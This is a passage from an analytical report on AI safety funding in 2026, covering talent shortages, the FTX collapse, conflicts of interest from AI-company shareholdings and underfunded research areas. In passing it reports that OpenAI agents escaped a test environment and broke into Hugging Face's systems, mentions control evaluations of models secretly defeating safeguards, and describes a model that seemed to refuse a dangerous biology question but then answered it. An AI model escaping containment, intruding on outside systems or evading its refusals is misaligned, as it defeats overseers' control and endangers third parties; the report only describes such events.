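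Nonprofits don't always have to match a company's full offer, because some researchers prefer to work outside the companies. Others may want to join a company for reasons besides pay. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes moving to Anthropic after almost seven years at the field's main funder, where he led research on the risks of advanced AI. His new job would be to help design the character of Claude, the company's model, work that no nonprofit could offer at any salary.

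When a researcher leaves a nonprofit to do safety work at a company, the philanthropic part of the field has one fewer person to fund and a salary left unspent. Heavy hiring by companies can therefore make nonprofits look more saturated with funding even if the field as a whole has lost nobody.

When money grows faster than the supply of people, there may also be fewer people left to start new organisations. *Defensive Hiring*, a study of American industries, finds that when established firms spend more on research, fewer new firms appear in the same industry. The link is stronger where the supply of researchers responds less to pay. These are correlations among commercial firms, so they are only suggestive for nonprofits, but when a company hires a senior safety researcher, it also removes a possible founder.

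MATS found that AI companies mostly use their own engineers, who already know their systems, to fill jobs adding safety measures to commercial models. The companies probably compete most with nonprofits for researchers who can develop and test new ideas, the people nonprofits find hardest to replace.

### Using computing power instead of staff

AI agents that do research offer a way around the shortage of people. AI safety buys so little of the world's computing power that it can double its purchases without noticeably raising the price, whereas doubling its hiring of senior researchers would noticeably raise their pay.

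Suppose research output is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers times the square root of the computing power they use, and that a field divides its budget equally between the two. If the supply elasticity of researchers is 0.5, doubling the budget adds 26 percent more researchers and 100 percent more computing power. Output then rises by 59 percent, compared with 26 percent if the field could spend money only on people. This advantage depends on computing power substituting for staff time, and the gain will run out sooner if AI agents still need the same scarce people to direct and check them.

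A project might need 100 hours of a researcher's time, 10 to choose the question and interpret the results and 90 to write code and run experiments. If agents take over the 90 hours but the researcher spends 20 hours checking their work, each project takes the researcher 30 hours. The researcher can then complete more than three times as many projects, and the budget can grow a lot before researchers run out of time. After that, more computing adds nothing unless agents also get better at checking the work or choosing questions.

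MATS's interviews in late 2025 suggest that checking AI's work matters a great deal. Some teams at leading AI companies said AI had completely changed how they worked within three years, and teams were moving towards agents that build whole software features alone. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools because they noticed and corrected badly designed code, while juniors often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more people with good judgment about which research to pursue. Agents have improved a lot since the interviews, so the change may come sooner. Better agents should also need less checking, which would weaken the advantage of senior staff.

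Funders are already acting on this possibility. The large grants to Resolution and Redwood Research both include money for computing. It is too early to tell whether either group would gain more from another million dollars of computing or from a few more researchers.

AI is also taking over some of the work around research. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS used a language model to screen out applicants who clearly fell short and score the rest, then passed the top 600 or so to its mentors. This left reviewers with about 1,600 fewer people to consider. In the spring, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* had reported that people who ran such programs were usually very sceptical of letting AI review CVs. MATS set out to evaluate the new process before its autumn round, and a good result would matter to any organisation with thousands of applications and few people to read them.

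Replacing junior staff with agents would free up supervisors' time now but could leave the field with fewer supervisors later. Researchers usually learn to choose questions and judge results by doing years of routine work under supervision. If an agent can do this work, an organisation has less reason to hire and teach a beginner, especially one who may soon leave for an AI company. Donors could pay organisations to train people anyway, but training would take time that senior researchers might otherwise spend directing agents.

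## How plentiful money changes conduct and independence

A sudden increase in funding can change how people behave. It may attract applicants who care more about the money than the work, draw researchers towards projects that funders find easy to approve, and make organisations reluctant to criticise companies whose shares have made their donors rich. AI safety had some early experience of this in 2022, when a cryptocurrency billionaire offered the field far more money than it was used to.

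### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. In February 2022 his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund to pay for work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. The fund said it planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and might give as much as $1 billion.

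The fund spent quickly. It reported that June that it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, given budgets to more than 100 regrantors, and received over 1,700 applications to an open call. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a post that looks back on this period, puts the total eventually awarded at roughly $150 million to $200 million. Some of the biggest recipients were bioscience firms with no clear connection to effective altruism.

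In early November, customers rushed to withdraw deposits that FTX could not repay. The Future Fund's staff resigned on November 10, warning that the fund would probably never pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

When FTX collapsed, grantees who were still waiting for their money lost it, and those who already had it might have to give it back. The administrators of a bankrupt company can sometimes reclaim payments it made before the collapse and share the money among its creditors. Unspent grants were the easiest to reclaim, so a careful charity that had saved its grant was more exposed than one that had spent it immediately. Some grantees, such as the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, returned money voluntarily. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, repaid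 about $27 million in a settlement, as much as it had received from FTX in the year of the collapse. One commenter wasn't sure how often the administrators actually reclaimed grants.

The collapse also hurt people who had never applied to the fund, because other funders had more applicants and less money. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar for grants. The growth in funding in 2026 carries less risk of this kind. Donors may give less if AI shares fall, but nobody will ask grantees to return lawful gifts from earlier years.

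### Opportunistic applicants

Even before the collapse, some effective altruists worried about whom the money was attracting. In April 2022 a pseudonymous writer, CitizenTen, published "The Vultures Are Circling", which *The funding conversation we left unfinished* quotes at length. CitizenTen described people boasting online that they had won grants by pretending to care about a cause, and reported hearing of Discord groups that shared ways to game applications. One temptation was the Atlas Fellowship's unconditional $50,000 scholarship. A month later, Ben Kuhn argued in the title of a post that grift was a bigger risk of free spending than bad publicity or self-serving reasoning.

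CitizenTen's account is mostly hearsay. CitizenTen gave no count of dishonest applicants, and people who boast about fooling a funder may be lying about having done it. Money from the Future Fund's open call was also hard to get. By June, the fund had approved 69 of those applications, or about 4 percent.

Poor applicants can do damage even when funders reject nearly all of them. Suppose 1,000 people apply for grants and 100 of them deserve one. Reviewers approve 90 percent of the deserving applicants and mistakenly approve 5 percent of the others, so they fund 90 good projects and 45 bad ones. News of easy money attracts another 1,500 applicants, none of them deserving. If the reviewers are as accurate as before, they now fund the same 90 good projects and 120 bad ones, and the share of bad projects rises from a third to 57 percent. The reviewers will probably also make more mistakes because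 they have more to read.

Applications to the training program SPAR recently rose just as steeply, but some of the new applicants were strong, so the effect there should be milder than in the example.

The new applicants of 2026 seem more often inexperienced than dishonest. In the podcast *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Austin describes very young undergraduates who have read about the coming wave of philanthropy and feel they should do something about it. He often thinks they are badly placed to help direct the money. He would prefer them to start organisations or projects, since those are scarce when money is plentiful. These students are responding to the money without trying to cheat anyone, which fits Hazell's experience at Coefficient Giving.

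A commenter on the 2022 retrospective suggests asking applicants for "proof of novel work", meaning something they have already done about the problem that others haven't, such as a detailed analysis or a small side project. This would screen out people who have only learned the right vocabulary, but also some people who can't afford to work unpaid. AI models now make it easy to produce a plausible analysis, so a finished experiment would be better evidence than an essay.

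The same commenter also says that the best uses of extra money are often in areas that few people understand, with applicants who have little track record, and that these areas are also the easiest to game. Some funders respond by closing applications and supporting only people they know or find themselves. That keeps out opportunists, but it gives even more weight to past connections and grants.

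### Safe projects and ambitious ones

Funding may also affect what honest researchers choose to work on. Dan Braun, who works on interpretability (understanding what happens inside AI models), wrote in *Dan Braun's Shortform* in 2026 that he wished the median AI safety researcher were much more ambitious and that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition". By ambitious research he meant work aimed at solving fundamental problems, which often leads nowhere but could greatly improve our ability to control AI. His examples included a mathematical theory of deep learning, research on the basic nature of agents, and Steven Byrnes's work on AI that resembles the human brain.

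Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, agreed about jobs but not about funding. Many of the jobs are at AI companies, he said, which push people towards the problems that matter to the companies now. He was glad that the Alignment Research Center had pursued its theoretical work, but he couldn't think of an ambitious direction that he wanted the field to reward more. He thought mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer how a model works, had probably been bad for AI safety overall, because its researchers could have done something more useful. He also thought its ambitious mood had made the research worse. Shlegeris sees the funding system from a favourable position, since Redwood has one of its largest grants, but his point about wasted talent doesn't depend on that.

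A Coefficient Giving grantmaker said the organisation had made around $40 million in grants over about a year for technical research that used mathematical methods to seek stronger assurances of safety. The figure covered only people who were trying to reduce the risk of misaligned AI and knew the existing literature well. It exceeded SFF's total spending at the time. The grantmaker wanted to spend more and didn't think the figure settled the argument.

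Forty million dollars is 11 percent of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025 and 4 percent of its expected total for 2026. Those shares are fairly small, but the narrow definition leaves out ambitious experiments, and the $40 million can't include Resolution's $160 million, some of which will pay for theoretical work.

Braun later said that he wasn't blaming grantmakers and would say the same of probably any research field. All the directions he had named had some funding. But he expected that Byrnes could earn at least ten times as much by joining an AI company and doing less ambitious safety research. If he is right, a researcher whose grant covers living costs still has a strong financial reason to leave for a company. That reason gets stronger as company pay rises, even if philanthropists become more willing to take risks.

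Funding could favour safe work even if every funder wanted to do the most good. Suppose a safe project has an 80 percent chance of producing 1 unit of value, and an ambitious one has a 5 percent chance of producing 30. The expected values are 0.8 and 1.5, so the ambitious project is the better choice. But if funders decide after two years whether to renew grants based on results, the ambitious researcher has a 95 percent chance of losing support, compared with 20 percent for the safe one. Even a funder that backs ten independent ambitious projects with these odds has about a 60 percent chance that all of them fail.

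Funders could renew such grants based on the quality of the attempt instead, but that requires someone who can judge it. One commenter guessed that only a few dozen people can seriously evaluate the less conventional proposals. Those people often have strong opinions and favourite projects. Braun suspected that funders underuse even the reviewers they have. He knew that leading interpretability researchers received far fewer requests to assess proposals than they could handle, so funders could easily ask them more often.

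Other commenters doubted that researchers should try to be more ambitious. One thought that ambition often makes research worse, because people avoid interesting questions when they can't yet see how to scale up the answers. Another pointed out that the median AI safety researcher is probably new to the field, and perhaps to research, and is better off with small projects that give quick feedback. Braun agreed that narrow projects can be valuable, especially for new researchers.

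The case about jobs is therefore much stronger than the case about grants. The best test of the grants case would compare approval and renewal rates for ambitious and cautious proposals that specialists had rated as equally valuable. Until a funder publishes that comparison, the argument depends mainly on how much good ambitious research does, and Braun and Shlegeris disagree about that for reasons that have little to do with money.

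### How early grants lead to later ones

A small early grant can greatly affect who receives money later. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) measured this in *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding*, using the review scores and funding decisions for every proposal by a recent PhD in a €2 billion Dutch grant program. Reviewers ranked the proposals, and the program funded them from the top until the money ran out. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff had almost the same scores, so any large difference in their later careers was probably due to the grant rather than ability.

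Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further research funding as the narrow losers, a gap of about €180,000. The researchers found no evidence that this was because the first grant had helped the winners achieve more. Winning seems to have been an advantage in itself. Part of the gap also arose because the losers applied for other grants less often after failing.

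AI safety funders give past grantees an advantage. According to Manifund, more than 95 percent of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had already received a Speculation Grant, so applicants who don't get that small grant usually miss the much larger round. Coefficient Giving often asks favoured grantees to think bigger, which also helps those who have won funding before.

Some of this favouritism is sensible, because a grantmaker who has followed a research group for three years knows much more about it than a Dutch panel knew about a recent PhD. But if one of two equally good groups was luckier early on, only that group will have a record for the grantmaker to study. More money doesn't correct this if funders can only look closely at groups they already know.

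The effect on rejected applicants may be easier to reduce. Many applicants whom AI safety programs reject are early in their careers, and a little encouragement might keep them applying. Harms's public list of promising applicants he couldn't fund gave those people a reason to try again. SFF could repeat the Dutch study on its own records by comparing applicants who scored just above and just below the funding cutoff.

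### Fortunes invested in AI companies

Some AI safety groups test models from the leading companies, investigate their failures or argue for laws to restrict them. Critics worry that these groups won't be frank if their donors own shares in the companies. Several large funders have had such a tie, according to the companies' announcements. *Anthropic raises $124 million to build more reliable, general AI systems* (2021) names the main investors in the company's first large funding round. OpenAI gave the size of its foundation's stake when it restructured in 2025.

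| Funder | Tie to an AI company | Expected giving in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic in 2021 | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | Owns about 26% of OpenAI | $250M |
| Macroscopic | Invested in Anthropic in 2021, as the Center for Emerging Risk Research | $100M |
| SFF | Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's 2021 round | $64M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Its co-founder Eric Schmidt invested in Anthropic in 2021 | $20M |

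These five funders account for 77 percent of Manifund's total for 2026. However, Anthropic's announcement only shows who bought shares in 2021, and ownership may have changed since. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* says that Moskovitz and Tuna have donated their Anthropic stake. If so, the figure falls to 23 percent, though the commenter points out that whoever received the stake may now have the conflict of interest instead.

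The share is likely to grow. Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares, in addition to its co-founders' pledges, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Coefficient Giving may well direct some of this wealth, since Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls it "a favorite of Anthropic executives". Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor that the organization was definitely not "the Anthropic Foundation".

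Donors can influence a group without asking it for anything. The same commenter imagines people who support a pause in AI development but stop writing about it to avoid annoying future donors. An adviser might also stop recommending pause groups to its other clients, because an Anthropic donor may feel that their own gifts indirectly support those groups by freeing up the other clients' money. Groups that take money from such donors may lose public trust even if it never changes what they say.

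There is some evidence that people behave this way. Another commenter, who had talked to Bankman-Fried, admits that he was afraid to insult him even after FTX collapsed, in case Bankman-Fried regained his influence, and that this fear sometimes made him too cautious. This is one person's recollection, but it is an admission against his own interest.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on detecting pandemics and tests AI models, is a more encouraging case. In April 2026 it was waiting to hear whether the OpenAI Foundation, whose board is almost identical to the company's, would fund its detection work. Its AI team nevertheless published a critical assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which found that the model sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous biology question but then gave information that answered it. The foundation later gave SecureBio $17.2 million for detection.

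SecureBio keeps separate leadership and budgets for its two divisions, which should make this kind of frankness easier but can't rule out criticism softening gradually without anyone intending it. OpenAI had also paid SecureBio's costs for testing the model. This arrangement is common, and it ties an assessor to a company more closely than a donor's shares in that company do. The conflict would remain even if no donor held shares.

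In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the incident. Coefficient Giving had awarded Redwood the $36 million grant in November 2025. Berger defends such funding by arguing that governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves.

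One critical report on OpenAI is weak evidence of Redwood's independence. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from a Facebook fortune, which gives Redwood no obvious reason to be lenient towards OpenAI, and a donor who owned Anthropic shares might even welcome a harsh report on its rival. A better test would be whether the same assessors are as severe with companies their donors have invested in as with those companies' competitors. Investigators also depend on companies for access, and OpenAI chose whom to invite.

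### Policies against these conflicts

Coefficient Giving invests in some for-profit companies that work on AI safety and biosecurity. In October 2026 it announced that it would donate the shares it receives from these investments to a charity that provides mosquito nets. The purpose is to keep its AI policy work "credibly independent", according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The donation is immediate, so by default neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest in the companies. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving expects to have invested hundreds of millions of dollars in this way by the end of 2027.

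The policy prevents a conflict of interest in which Coefficient Giving would own part of a company that tests AI models while paying for advocacy of laws that require such tests. Giving the shares to a malaria charity is better than giving them to an AI safety group, because the charity has no role in assessing AI companies.

The policy covers only shares that Coefficient Giving receives in future, not shares that donors own themselves, and the words "by default" allow exceptions. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* says that the organisation advises a wide range of donors and that several entities award the grants it recommends. An Anthropic co-founder could therefore keep a large stake in the company and still fund AI safety groups on Coefficient Giving's advice.

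Coefficient Giving might also gain indirectly from the donated shares. It has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years and made its largest grant to the charity in August. If the shares became very valuable, Coefficient Giving could give the charity less cash and spend the savings elsewhere. This incentive is probably weak, because the charity says it could use $4 billion to $5 billion in new funding over six years, far more than the shares are likely to raise soon.

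Personal ties need separate rules. Coefficient Giving requires staff to disclose gifts worth more than $50 from grantees and to get approval before accepting any outside payment. These rules don't cover friendships or the chance that a grantmaker will want a job at an AI company, such as the one Carlsmith took at Anthropic.

Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy, according to Manifund. This protects it from the donors whose influence worries critics most. But as worded, the rule would still allow a gift from an early investor in an AI company who had never worked for one, even if that investor owned far more of the company than most of its employees do. The rule also doesn't cover where grantees get the rest of their money, so a group could receive an Astralis grant while OpenAI paid it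 to test OpenAI's models.

Astralis's policy also has a drawback, because it rules out donations from the employees who are likely to provide much of the field's new money. If every funder did the same, some useful work would go unfunded. It makes more sense for only a few funders to refuse this money and specialise in the groups that most need to be independent.

The commenter who worried about silence on a pause suggests that groups could publish what proportion of their budget comes from people who work at leading AI companies or have much of their wealth in AI shares, and that many could cap that proportion. The most sensitive groups could refuse large gifts from such people, and funders could give them longer grants with some independent protection against non-renewal. A group with three years of money in the bank can publish an unwelcome finding without risking next month's salaries,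 although it will still be thinking about renewal in its third year.

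## Which areas of AI safety remain short of money

Hundreds of people work in some areas of AI safety, and fewer than ten work in others. A small area isn't necessarily neglected, so a donor needs to know why it is small before deciding whether money would help.

### Three reasons why an area may be small

Funders may have overlooked an underfunded area because none of their grantmakers knows the subject or because the people who work on it are outside their networks. In that case, qualified people would do the work if someone paid them. Alternatively, very few people may be able to do the work, perhaps because nobody trains them or because AI companies hire them first. Or well-informed people may have looked at the area and decided that work on it is unlikely to achieve much.

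| Why the area is small | What funders see | What a large new fund would do |
|---|---|---|
| Funders overlooked it | More good applications than they have money for | Quickly pay for more work of similar quality |
| Qualified people are scarce | Few strong applicants and many unfilled posts | Raise pay, or sit unspent until more people have trained |
| Informed people think it unpromising | Competent applications that specialists rate low | Pay for more work with few useful results |

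If funders ignore an area for ten years, few people will train for it, and a new funder will then find few qualified applicants. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026, finds that money and research attention tend to arrive years apart. So a lack of good applicants in a fund's first year is weak evidence that the area couldn't use the money by the fifth year.

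Asking experts what extra money would do can help to separate these causes. In *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), 53 specialists rated technical research areas from a list of 105 for importance and tractability, each on a scale from 1 to 5. An area was important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. It was tractable if another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

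An area that funders have overlooked should score high on both importance and tractability. One that is short of people, or needs a far larger program, should score high on importance but low on tractability. Nine raters gave oversight and monitoring of AI agents average scores of 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability, so it looked like a good place for more money. Mainstream machine learning theory, such as the study of why very large networks generalise well, ranked near the bottom.

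These ratings are only a rough guide. Each area received about five ratings on average, and the experts gave them between December 2024 and March 2025, before the large increase in funding. An area that could have used $10 million then may have received it since.

### What leaders in the field want more of

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects). In February 2026, before that year's summit, the organisers surveyed the attendees, and 59 agreed to have their answers published.

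Respondents rated whether the community should put more or fewer resources into various risks "on the current margin", from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power, had the highest average, at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more work on it. "Better futures", which concerns how well things go if humanity survives, averaged +0.51.

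Takeover by misaligned AI, the field's traditional concern, averaged −0.14. Respondents who expected AI to be able to automate more than 90 percent of jobs by 2032 leaned towards more resources for work on takeover, while those who expected this later leaned clearly towards fewer.

Another question asked which of 14 sub-fields most needed significantly more resources, and respondents could choose up to three. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between the United States and China. Technical AI safety research ranked tenth, chosen by only 15 percent of the 58 people who answered.

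Attendees also wrote memos for the summit, and the organisers' summary of them lists as a point of broad agreement that talent, not funding, is the binding constraint on AI safety. This is compatible with the survey, because "resources" can mean people as well as money. Someone who wanted more resources for advocacy may have wanted more good advocates and seen no shortage of money to pay them. The survey therefore shows which areas attendees wanted to grow, but not which were short of money. The statement about talent is weaker evidence than the survey results, because attendees did not vote on it.

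Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected to the sample. He argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, given them memos by some of the most prominent supporters of those views, then polled them and presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. He guessed that the people invited represented about 30 percent of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. He also found the question about margins confusing. Some people may have imagined a growing total and voted to expand almost everything, while others may have assumed a fixed total, where more for one risk meant less for another.

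The organiser who replied accepted that the summit selected for certain views but thought Kulveit overstated the effect of the memos. The organisers had highlighted some memos at the start but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and some of the highlighted ones did relatively poorly. The organiser also thought many people had probably answered before reading the memos.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, named five groups whose views differ from those of the summit's main circle: people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), supporters of a pause in AI development, academic machine learning researchers, people who study how AI interacts with society and with other AI systems, and people around Anthropic. One attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented. Ngo was more concerned that the averages gave the few people who shape the field's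 thinking the same weight as everyone else at a large gathering.

Kulveit's point about the memos applies mainly to the result on human takeover, which several widely read memos had promoted. It explains the low rank of technical research less convincingly. The missing groups would probably also have had opposing effects on that ranking, since supporters of a pause would presumably have favoured advocacy and academics would have favoured research. And many attendees may have thought technical research valuable but already well supplied.

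### Where the grants and trainees go

Technical research receives a large share of the money, but finding out how much any one research area received is much harder. Manifund counted 232 grants for 2025 on Coefficient Giving's two public AI lists. Those lists group grants by fund, so someone would have to read and classify the grants one by one to total each area.

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to its call for technical research proposals, described 21 areas and starred the funder's favourites. These included control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold if a model were secretly trying to defeat them, and the search for situations in which models competently pursue goals their developers tried to rule out. The guide also marked areas where the funder would apply a high bar, and encouraged applicants to avoid them if they had a choice. The call had a budget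 of $40 million, according to O'Brien and colleagues.

A funder that rejected an applicant in one of the high-bar areas probably had doubts about the subject, and a larger budget might not have changed its decision. Such an area can stay small even when money is plentiful, particularly when one funder provides more than half of the total funding. Another funder could help if it had good reasons to disagree, but it would be trusting its own judgment over that of people who know the field well.

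Training programs influence where the next researchers will work. In December 2026, Garg collected projects from four fellowships (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and classified them by theme in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*. Garg describes each project as a bet by a senior researcher. Mentors mostly offer projects in their own specialties, so an area with few senior people gets few trainees, even if many applicants are interested. Project counts therefore help identify areas where supervision is scarce, but they don't show whether those areas lack money.

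The categories also overlap. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026. One of them, on detecting signs of deception inside a model, is labelled alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability, so a count by theme could include it three times. The list also includes a project on regulating companies that make DNA to order.

By one estimate, more than 80 percent of full-time technical researchers do empirical work, mostly experiments on language models, and most fellowship teams do the same. Research fellowships also produce far more people than policy fellowships. The summit's attendees wanted to expand nearly the opposite areas. One of them complained that most fellowships work as internship programs for the AI companies, and wanted more effort to recruit experienced people who could lead organisations.

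### Foundational alignment theory

Some researchers try to define goals, concepts or willingness to accept correction precisely enough to prove things about very capable AI. Rough public estimates for eight lines of this work total 14 to 73 full-time people. Two popular branches of interpretability have 150 to 300 between them, though some people may be counted in both.

*Why I funded PIBBSS*, a donor's explanation of a $25,000 gift, mentions that large funders were then moving away from agent foundations, the best-known branch of this kind of theory, and from interpretability. PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety. The donor admitted that the gift would probably make little difference because the group already had a large budget.

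There is much more money now. If each researcher costs $300,000 a year, employing all 73 people in the higher estimate would cost about $22 million, a little over half of what Coefficient Giving recently put into mathematical approaches to safety in about a year. Coefficient Giving's funding also covers work outside those eight lines, but Resolution's grant will pay for some theory too, so the area as a whole doesn't look short of money. Coefficient Giving's support for Tsimerman's institute suggests that it considers people scarcer than money.

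Research on particular theories can still be short of money because specialists disagree strongly about which ones are worth pursuing. The Corrigibility Research Fund has paid out only about $207,000 in grants and prizes this year, including $75,000 in prizes, and this total is less than the assumed cost of one researcher. ILIAD, which supports foundational work by people outside conventional academic careers, has a rolling call for projects but doesn't publish the size of its grants.

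Lightcone Commons may do more for unconventional theorists. Its evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who led much of the early theoretical work at MIRI. Theorists whom Coefficient Giving turns down can now reach evaluators who know their subject and may judge their work differently.

### The moral status of AI systems

An AI system has moral status if what happens to it matters for its own sake, so that people could wrong it. Researchers also call this subject AI welfare, digital minds or digital sentience. It doesn't fit neatly into AI safety, because most of the field tries to prevent AI systems from causing harm, while this work is about harm done to them. A funder can therefore easily leave it out without having judged it unpromising.

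At least two of the larger funders cover AI welfare. It is one of Macroscopic's three priorities within AI safety, according to Manifund. Longview has a private fund for digital minds and has invited proposals for research and applied work on the subject. Neither funder publishes how much it gives to this area, and Longview's fund has no working web page. Macroscopic names only one AI program, which is for governance and has a single grants director.

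Harms's corrigibility round received almost no proposals on AI welfare, which is some evidence that people working on the subject are scarce. But his fund was small and new, and a philosopher of mind may never have heard of it. Nobody seems to have published a count of the people working on AI welfare.

It is also unclear what would count as progress on digital sentience. One respondent to the summit survey wanted more resources for it because it seemed the most confused area. Early work in such an area can be very valuable if it gives later researchers a method, but a large sum spent before anyone has a method may mostly produce more opinions. Small grants to many different approaches are therefore more attractive than one large institute, at least until some approach produces results that its critics accept.

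### Concentration of power

People who work on this problem study how companies, governments or small groups could use AI to escape the limits that normally restrain them, and how laws or technical safeguards could stop them. The subject had the strongest support in the summit survey, but little money seems to be reserved for it.

The new GTR AI Safety Fund lists power concentration as one of six topics it supports. If it divided about $10 million a year equally among them, power concentration would receive less than $2 million. SFF's Freedom Track recommended $31.22 million in 2026, after SFF had expected $2 million to $4 million. Its recipients need not work on power concentration, because SFF's tracks differ in what their recommenders value. In 2025, for example, the freedom recommenders favoured MIRI, which is best known for its work on misaligned AI.

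O'Brien and colleagues included methods for mitigating power concentration in their list, but too few experts rated the topic for them to report a score. This more likely reflects the mix of experts they surveyed than a lack of work on the topic. Of the respondents who gave their background, 84 percent worked in machine learning or computer science and only 7 percent in public policy or governance. Every area of fairness and privacy also received too few ratings, although both are established research subjects.

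Philanthropists might have to pay for this work. One summit respondent argued that national security agencies will probably deal with terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, but that these agencies are themselves a more likely source of authoritarian risk. A government may be reluctant to fund research on limiting its own power, and an AI company has a similar conflict of interest.

Of the five areas discussed here, preventing people from using AI to seize power is arguably the most overlooked. People who know the field widely support this work, but few funders mention it by name and it has no obvious source of public money. Lawyers, political scientists and former officials already have many of the relevant skills, so finding people should be easier than in theoretical alignment. The main doubt is whether there are enough concrete projects, since agreeing on the goal is much easier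 than designing something that would achieve it.

### Information security

Security specialists try to stop outsiders, employees or the AI systems themselves from stealing or tampering with advanced models. Experts in the 2025 survey thought this work very important but doubted that $10 million would achieve much.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability with $10M |
|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 |
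| Supply chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| Confidential computing and isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Security of model weights and keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| *For comparison:* tests of AI's hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 |

Each average comes from only four to seven ratings, so small differences between these areas mean little. With four raters, a one-point change in one rating moves the average by 0.25. But the gap between importance and tractability appears in all four security areas, and it is much smaller for tests of AI's hacking ability. O'Brien and colleagues recommend coordinated programs lasting two to five years and costing more than $10 million.

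A larger budget alone may not be enough to improve AI security. Much of the work has to happen inside AI companies, because an outside charity can't redesign the access controls on a company's servers. The companies can also pay for this work themselves. Philanthropy is probably more useful for training people, open research and independent checks, which no single company has much reason to fund.

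Some new programs in 2026 are aimed at these gaps. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. Recruiting people who already have the skills should help sooner than training beginners, as long as they don't all join the same few companies.

SFF has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections in which leading AI companies check each other for security risks before models are released. Tallinn will give at least $5 million of it. The prize could pay for a lot of inspection, but its success depends on rival companies agreeing to let each other in, which is harder to secure than the money.

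### Work outside the United States and Britain

American universities and companies lead AI safety research, according to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which draws on a large database of publications. Chinese organisations are less prominent in it than in other kinds of AI research. China has many able AI researchers, so a general lack of technical talent can't explain this. Funding, the priorities of Chinese institutions and the difficulty of working across borders could all contribute, but publication data can't separate their effects.

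Of the five areas, this one has probably gained the most from new funds. Astralis focuses on AI safety and international cooperation in Asia, including China, and on safety and governance in Europe. It gave about $20 million a year at first, then aimed for $100 million in 2026, and wants to give the same amount in 2027. Manifund lists the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the European Union team of the Institute for Law & AI among its grantees.

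Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic also offered about $10 million for work on how "middle powers" could make AI safer. These are countries that don't lead AI development but can influence it, for example by supplying chips, building data centres or acting as neutral inspectors. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million. The funders' examples of middle powers include Britain, France, Japan and Singapore, and British groups may receive much of the money because so many already exist.

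Access to funding may now be a bigger problem than the total amount available. Astralis has 12 staff and normally accepts no unsolicited requests, so a new group in Seoul or São Paulo has to become known to it or wait for an open call. The GTR fund is easier to approach because it takes applications from any country at any time, asks for a proposal of only one to three pages, and aims to give a first response within 21 days.

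People with the right experience may be harder to find than money. A project to advise the Japanese government needs someone who understands advanced AI, speaks Japanese and has the trust of officials in Tokyo. A fellowship in California or London can teach someone about AI, but learning Japanese and earning officials' trust take years. Funders would probably do better to recruit people who already have the local knowledge and pay for them to learn about AI safety. Even that takes time, and Astralis plans to increase its annual giving about fivefold in much less time than it takes to build a career in government.

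## Why political advocacy receives less than research

Advocacy means arguing for a policy to the people who can adopt it, or to the voters they answer to. Many leaders in the 2026 summit survey wanted the field to put more resources into advocacy, but its share of funding has been small. In 2025, someone familiar with the field's funding guessed that direct political advocacy got about 2.5 percent of all AI safety spending, which is $20 million if the total was around $800 million. The true figure could be a few times higher or lower, because funders often don't publish their political grants.

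US tax law makes advocacy harder to fund than research, and many donors fear the publicity. Some funders also looked closely at particular advocacy groups and doubted that they would do much good. It matters to donors which explanation is right, because individuals can get around a tax rule fairly easily, but funding lobbying that backfires is worse than donating nothing.

### What US law allows

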